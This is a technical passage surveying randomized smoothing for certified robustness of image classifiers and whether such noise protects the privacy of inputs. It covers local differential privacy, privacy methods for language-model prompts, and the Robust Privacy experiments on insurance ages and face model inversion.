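A separate denoiser also adds computation to every noisy run. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to give an image and its noisy versions similar internal representations, and then to classify them directly. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than with Carlini and colleagues' method, using about 1/85 of the computation.

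For 1-norm perturbations, the choice of noise can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of bound. Lin and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images. At a radius of 0.5, Laplace noise gives a certified accuracy of 55.7% with the original PixelDP bound and 60.4% with Teng and colleagues' bound, while uniform noise gives 69.8%. At a radius of 3, the accuracies are 6.4%, 7.1% and 29.2%, respectively.

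### Noise and accuracy

The table above uses the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of a method's results. Sun and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet with two noise levels:

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

Doubling the noise makes it possible to certify a radius of 2, but it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points on unattacked images, which are nearly all the images most systems receive. Shpilevskiy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smoothing could still certify robustness only against small attacks and lowered accuracy on legitimate inputs.

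The accuracy lost to noise has fallen. At a σ of about 0.25, PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer and colleagues, lost 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet, while Carlini and colleagues lost 5.8, starting from a classifier with 88.6% accuracy. Their smoothed classifier is more accurate than PixelDP's original network was without noise. Predictors that choose the noise for each image or hide irrelevant pixels can reduce the loss further in some settings.

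High noise destroys much of the information in an image, so diffusion models tend to invent details when they denoise it, sometimes from the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues reached 13.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 3, well below the 23.4% of the best earlier method, which trained its networks specially for smoothing. Running the diffusion model differently helps. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, an 18-step procedure that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

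### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks limit the ∞-norm of the perturbation. Converting a 2-norm certificate to the ∞-norm divides its radius by √d for an image with d values (see the section on neighbours). This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A change of one level out of 255 in every value of an ImageNet photograph has a 2-norm of 1.52, so a certified radius of 1 does not cover it.

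A common benchmark allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels. Certifying against all such changes on ImageNet requires a 2-norm radius of 12.2. An image with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would need noise with σ = 9.5 to reach that radius, and no classifier could recognize a photograph under so much noise. On CIFAR-10 the required radius is 1.74. The denoising classifier with σ = 1 in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 7.3% at about that radius.

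Another kind of noise cannot avoid this loss. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution protects every possible classifier against ∞-norm perturbations of size r, its standard deviation must grow in proportion to r√d on nearly all pixels. Kumar and colleagues found the same rate for a large class of distributions with independent noise on each pixel, and showed that Gaussian noise is close to the best of them. The core of the argument is short:

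1. An attacker who moves every value by r, up or down, moves the image a distance of r√d along one of 2^d diagonal directions.
2. The noise has to spread over a comparable distance along that diagonal. Otherwise the noisy versions of the two images hardly overlap, and some classifier could tell them apart.
3. The variance of the noise along a diagonal, averaged over all the diagonals, equals the average variance per pixel. A typical pixel therefore needs a standard deviation of the order of r√d.

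Nothing in these steps depends on the shape of the noise or requires it to be independent between pixels.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a result from data privacy. When a program privately publishes the averages of d columns in a database, one person's record can affect all d averages at once, just as an ∞-norm attacker can change all d pixels. Known lower bounds limit how little noise the program can add. Zheng and colleagues used them to derive a lower bound on the noise needed for smoothing, and Gaussian noise exceeds it only by a factor that grows like √(log d).

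Step 2 assumes the worst possible classifier, one that exploits any difference between the two noise distributions. A certificate that uses more information about the actual network could avoid the barrier. A predictor that changes the problem could also avoid it, and the adaptive masks in the previous section did improve results by hiding pixels.

Cohen and colleagues give the second reply, which is that larger images tolerate more noise. If the width and height of an image double, each pixel becomes four, and averaging the four cuts the noise in half. The classifier can then tolerate twice the σ, but √d also doubles, so the ∞-norm radius stays the same.

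The measurements support this only in part. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy without attack at σ = 0.5 was 74.4% on ImageNet and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many labels. But an ImageNet photograph is seven times as wide, so matching CIFAR-10's ∞-norm radius at σ = 0.5 would take σ = 3.5. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' test, the same method's accuracy was only 26.8% at σ = 2. The comparison is rough because ImageNet is a harder task, but higher resolution does not seem to make up for the whole loss.

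PixelDP was also weaker against actual ∞-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under perturbations of 0.01 was 69%, which was 8 percentage points lower than that of Madry and colleagues' network. At 0.06, its accuracy was zero, compared with 22% for the other network.

### Changes that no small norm describes

Like slight rotations, some other changes hardly matter to a person but are large in every p-norm. Suppose a vertical edge separates a black area from a white one in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. If the camera moves so that the edge shifts by one pixel, 672 colour values change by the full range, which is a 2-norm of 26. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each value by half the range has a 2-norm of 17. Both norms are well above 3, the largest radius in the table of results.

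Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit a norm, and they leave those attacks out. The usual remedy is to randomize the change itself instead of the pixels. For example, a program could add one random number with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the brightness of the whole image. If "stop sign" then scores 0.9 and "yield sign" 0.1, the Gaussian formula certifies the label against any brightness shift below 0.26, as long as all values stay between 0 and 1. On an ImageNet photograph, that shift has a 2-norm of 99. The √d barrier does not apply because the attacker can move the image only along the same direction as the noise.

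Rotation is harder to certify because rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels. Two small rotations therefore do not give exactly the same image as one larger rotation, and the certificate must account for the difference. In 2021, Li, Weber and colleagues handled this with their TSS method, which achieved a certified accuracy of about 30% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

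To defend against stickers, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 classifying many narrow strips of the image separately and taking a vote. With 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a sticker 20 pixels wide can touch at most 39 of them, so it cannot change a label that leads by more than 78 votes.

Each of these certificates covers only the kind of change its designer specified. Nobody can write a formula for every way a street scene's appearance may change, so testing on varied real images remains necessary.

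### Checking a reported result

1. Which norm does the result use, and on what pixel scale? *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 79.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That looks like the common ∞-norm benchmark, but the norm is the 2-norm, in which 8/255 is a radius of only 0.03. The benchmark allows perturbations with a 2-norm 55 times as large.
2. Does a certified prediction also have to be correct? *KAN-Robust-Bench* defines certified accuracy as the share of test images whose radius reaches the threshold, without mentioning the true label. Read literally, this would count confident mistakes as successes.
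3. How large were the images, and how many noise draws did each one get? The ImageNet results in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* are for pictures of 64 × 64 pixels with 1,000 draws each. They are not directly comparable with results for full-size photographs and 10,000 draws.
4. How many test images are there? With 100, a difference of five percentage points may be luck.
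5. What is the accuracy without attack, and does the same classifier achieve it?
6. Did the classifier or the denoiser learn from outside data? A better pretrained classifier can raise certified accuracy even if the defence itself is no better.
7. Is the figure a proof or the outcome of an attack? Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower one.

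## Judging whether it protects the person who sends the input

A PixelDP network adds noise to every image it classifies, but this usually does not keep a person's photograph secret. The network typically runs on a server, which receives the exact image before adding the noise. Even somebody who saw only a noisy copy could learn a lot from it, because a classifier can work only if the noise leaves much of the picture intact.

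### Local differential privacy

**Local differential privacy** is meant for people who do not trust the server. Each person randomizes their data on their own device and sends only the result. Randomized response, the survey technique from the first section, works this way. Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy to collect statistics from browsers, phones and Windows computers, according to *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026).

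A randomized program on the person's device satisfies (ε,δ)-local differential privacy if the PixelDP inequality holds for every pair of possible inputs, however different they are. Suppose a phone adds Gaussian noise Z to every pixel of an image x and sends x + Z. A PixelDP network that adds its noise to the pixels computes the same x + Z on the server instead, so a single noisy copy has the same distribution in both cases.

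PixelDP requires that copy to hide changes to the image of size up to L, whereas local differential privacy requires it to hide the replacement of the whole image by any other. Local differential privacy therefore corresponds to PixelDP with L equal to the largest possible distance between two images. In the 2-norm, this distance is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, far above the radii of 0.5 to 3 in the previous section.

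### What one noisy copy reveals

Suppose an observer knows that a person sent one of two images, each with probability one half, and sees one noisy copy. The observer's best guess is the image closer to the noisy copy. This guess is wrong only if the noise moves the copy past the midpoint between the two images, so it is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where μ is the distance between the images divided by σ. At μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues consider borderline, the observer is right 69% of the time. The table shows the results for σ = 0.25.

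| Difference between the two images | 2-norm | μ | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value changes by 32 of 255 levels | 0.125 | 0.5 | 60% |
| The stop-sign image and a neighbour at its certified radius | 0.32 | 1.28 | 74% |
| One pixel changes from black to white | 1.73 | 6.9 | 99.97% |
| 40 pixels change by half the range in all three colours | 5.5 | 22 | practically always |
| Two 224 × 224 photographs differ by 0.1 per value (root mean square) | 39 | 155 | practically always |

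The noise hides a slight change of shade in one pixel, but people rarely need to keep that secret. The change in the fourth row could be the difference between a 3 and an 8 on a number plate. The last row compares two fairly similar photographs, and unrelated ones are usually further apart. Reducing μ to 1 for that pair would take noise with a standard deviation of 39 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, and no classifier could recognize anything through that much noise.

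On the more familiar (ε, δ) scale, the third row corresponds to an ε of about 53 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 5, which was already described as weak in the first section.

Robustness needs much less noise than secrecy because a certificate only requires one label to remain the most likely, whereas an observer can use every pixel of the noisy copy. For example, with 100,000 draws, an image can get a certified radius of up to 3.81σ. An observer who sees one noisy copy can still tell that image from a neighbour at this distance 97% of the time.

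The table assumes that the observer already has two candidate images. Without them, the observer has to reconstruct the picture, which is harder. But at σ = 0.25, the diffusion models in the previous section restored ImageNet photographs well enough for a classifier to label 82.8% of them correctly.

### What many copies reveal

A certificate needs many noisy copies of the input, and each copy reveals more about it. For a change of 2-norm 0.5 at σ = 0.25, one copy has μ = 2. Under the composition rule, which *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) restates, the squares of the μ values add up, so 100,000 copies together have μ = 2 × √100,000, or about 632. Anyone with all the copies could average them, which would reduce the noise on each pixel from σ = 0.25 to 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness level.

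If the phone added the noise itself, it could send one noisy copy of the image and get one noisy prediction. Sending enough copies for a robustness certificate would reveal the image. Lecuyer and colleagues did not claim that their method keeps the input secret.

The figure of 632 is an upper limit for an observer who sees everything. An outsider who sees only the final label learns far less, at most 3.3 bits, because there are only ten possible labels. Protecting the image from the server and limiting what the label reveals to outsiders require different methods.

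### Hiding the image from the server

Randomization protects an image from the server only if it happens before the image leaves the device. Ha and colleagues use a fixed, public network on the device to turn each image into a short list of numbers, which the device randomizes and sends to the server. They point out that their guarantee does not protect an image from a server that receives it before randomization.

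Their experiments show how much this protection reduces accuracy. They reduced each image to 64 numbers and tested a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with a strong change in brightness. The classifier was right on 83.7% of the images without randomization and on 11.8% with ordinary Laplace noise at ε = 7.5, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

The noise has to hide the difference between any two lists. Ha and colleagues shrink any list whose 1-norm exceeds a limit ρ down to that limit, so two lists can be up to 2ρ apart, and the Laplace noise needs a scale of 2ρ/ε. At ε = 7.5 this is 0.27ρ. The 64 numbers in a list have an average size of at most ρ/64, or 0.016ρ, so the noise scale is at least about 17 times their average size.

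Ha and colleagues' own method shifts noise away from the directions in which a change to the list most affects the classifier's scores. They find these directions using public images. The device stretches the list in those directions before randomizing it, and a fixed formula then shrinks it again, along with the noise in those directions. The shrinking is post-processing, so ε stays the same. Together with a mechanism that randomizes the direction of the whole list, this raised accuracy to 49.8%. At ε = 1, where the guarantee would be much more meaningful, accuracy was only 14.1%.

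Encryption can hide the image from the server without adding noise. *PRICE* (2026) classifies images from mobile devices using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Earlier systems of this kind were hard to use when answers were needed quickly. Encryption does not protect against an outsider who sees the decrypted answer.

### Text sent to language models

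Much of the recent work on private inputs concerns prompts, the text that people send to language models. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes the main approaches. Early methods turn each word into a vector, add noise to it and replace the word with one whose vector is near the result. Later methods change only sensitive words, or choose replacements from a short list of similar words. Others have a language model paraphrase the whole text, choosing each word partly at random. All of them trade off privacy against usefulness.

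For word-by-word methods, the privacy loss grows with the length of the text. If each word has an ε of 10, a 200-word review has a total ε of 2,000. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* points out that metric differential privacy can hide this growth, because longer texts are also further apart in the chosen metric. Word-by-word methods also keep the number of words the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover two texts of different lengths.

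The same paper tested whether an attacker could identify who wrote film reviews, using ten reviewers and a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On the original reviews the attacker scored 0.98. Word-by-word noise at ε = 10 reduced this to 0.28 for an attacker trained on the original texts, but only to 0.90 for one trained on noisy texts. Anyone who knows the method can produce noisy training texts, so 0.90 is the relevant figure. The noise reduced the score on a useful task, judging whether a review was positive, by more than it reduced this second attacker's score, from 0.71 to 0.52.

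Paraphrasing hid the authors better. On film reviews, the adaptive attacker's score fell to between 0.62 and 0.66, though the score for judging the review also fell, to about 0.4. On business reviews, the attacker's score fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.39, and the score for judging the review fell by about a third, from 0.51 to 0.33.

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that differential privacy is a poor fit for prompts, because language has no natural unit of sensitive information and no obvious measure of similarity. Differential privacy also does not protect a fact that all neighbouring prompts share. For example, if neighbours differ only in the patient's name, it does not protect the diagnosis.

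Current methods use very different units. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) works with single characters, whereas *DP-Fusion* (2025) classifies the paraphrasing method DP-Prompt as protecting whole documents. *DP-Fusion* also gives an example of a gap between training privacy and input privacy. DP-Decoding adds noise to a language model's output, which intuitively gives the prompt some protection, but its published analysis covers only the training data.

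Other systems add noise and also change where the computation happens. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) splits the work between the user's device and the server and randomizes what the device sends. It reports a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than earlier methods. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) uses local differential privacy as one of two layers of protection.

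### Robust Privacy: what the label reveals

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who sees only the classifier's answer, for example on a shared screen. It reverses the argument of Lecuyer and colleagues, who used privacy to prove robustness. If a classifier provably returns the same label for every input near x, an outsider cannot tell from the label which of those inputs the person sent.

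An input x has **(R,α)-Robust Privacy** under a classifier f if, with probability at least 1 − α, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p < R. With randomized smoothing, R is the certified radius and α is the failure probability of the sampling.

Jin and colleagues express the protection as a guessing game. An observer chooses any x′ within R of x. The service classifies either x or x′, chosen by a fair coin flip, and the observer sees the label and guesses which input produced it. The probability of a correct guess differs from one half by at most α/2.

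The proof has two cases. If the certificate is correct, both inputs have the same label, so the label doesn't help the observer, whose guess is right half the time. If the certificate is false, which has a probability of at most α, the guess might always be right. The observer is therefore right with probability at most (1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.01. By contrast, an observer with one noisy copy of the stop-sign image could tell it from a neighbour at its certified radius 74% of the time.

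A Lipschitz-constrained network with a deterministic certificate provides Robust Privacy with α = 0 without adding noise, although the network's output is not differentially private.

### The age experiment

Suppose an attacker knows everything about a patient except one number, such as age, and sees the label a health service gave the patient. If every age within R of the true one would produce the same label, the attacker cannot rule out any age in that interval. The interval has length 2R, or less if it extends past the range of possible ages.

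Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 insurance records, using a classifier that labels patients as high-risk or not. The classifier made no errors on the test records, so its label depended on the patient's data in a very regular way. For each patient labeled high-risk, the attack kept the other data fixed and searched for the lowest age between 0 and 60 that still gave this label. The possible ages then ran from that age to 60.

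| Noise, 5,000 draws per answer | Median interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.50 years | 100% |
| σ = 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| σ = 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

At σ = 1.0, the attacker's interval was 6.5 years longer and accuracy was almost 16 percentage points lower. A health service would probably not accept that trade-off. Using 5,000 draws instead of 1,000 improved both the interval and the accuracy, because the vote matched the ideal smoothed classifier more closely.

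The median certified radius at σ = 1.0 was 14.06, apparently in years of age. The search always ends at 60, so the interval does not contain the true age of a patient older than 60. The experiment therefore measures how precisely an attacker can locate the age at which the label changes, which is only part of guessing a patient's age.

### The face experiment

The second experiment used model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct what a class looks like. The target network recognized 1,000 people from the CelebA photographs. The attacker started from an artificial face, submitted slightly altered versions, and used the changes in the predicted label to decide how to adjust the face. A second network was used to check whether the final face looked like the intended person. Jin and colleagues attacked 100 of the identities and compared smoothing over 100 noisy copies with two other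 defences: DP-SGD, which protects training records during training, and randomized response, which sometimes replaces the predicted label with a random one.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
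| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomized response | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, smoothing reduced the attack's success to 4%, clearly beating the other defences in this test. But the result is little evidence about whether smoothing protects the person who sends an image, because the attacker wrote all the queries and the faces at risk belonged to people in the training data.

The comparison with DP-SGD is also weaker than it looks, because DP-SGD's ε ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee is meaningless at these values, but argue that more noise would mainly have reduced DP-SGD's accuracy further.

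The smoothed network returned a label for every query without checking for a certificate, so the 4% is the result of one attack, not a proven limit. The attack also used its recommended settings, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing could try larger alterations, which might change the label more often. Gradient masking misled researchers about private training in a similar way.

### How far the protection reaches

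Robust Privacy's guarantee applies only to the label. Suppose a service also displays its scores. The stop-sign image has a score of 0.9, while a neighbour at a distance of 1.2σ might have a score of only 0.53. Both are within the certified radius and have the same label, but anyone who sees the scores can tell them apart. Publishing the certified radius would also let people distinguish them.

Even the label can help an observer tell the two inputs apart if the service uses too few draws. With 100 draws, a majority vote on the neighbour returns "yield sign" about a quarter of the time, while a vote on the original almost never does. The observer can guess correctly about 63% of the time, well above 50.5%. The bound applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, so the service needs enough draws for its votes to match that classifier throughout the radius.

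Inputs farther away than the radius R have no protection, and the label itself may be the secret. If a health app recommends insulin, anyone who sees the recommendation learns something important about the user, however large R is.

The guarantee also differs from one person to the next, whereas differential privacy gives every input the same guarantee in advance. A patient whose data lie close to the decision boundary has a small radius and therefore little protection, and can't know this before sending the data. If the service abstains on uncertain inputs, the abstention reveals that the patient is a borderline case.

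Finally, Robust Privacy does not stop an attacker from copying the model. Jin and colleagues simulated this attack by training a second network on the labels that a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier returned for many queries. More noise made both the copy and the original less accurate. Copying relies on the broad pattern of labels across many inputs, which remains visible even if smoothing hides small differences around each input. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries instead.
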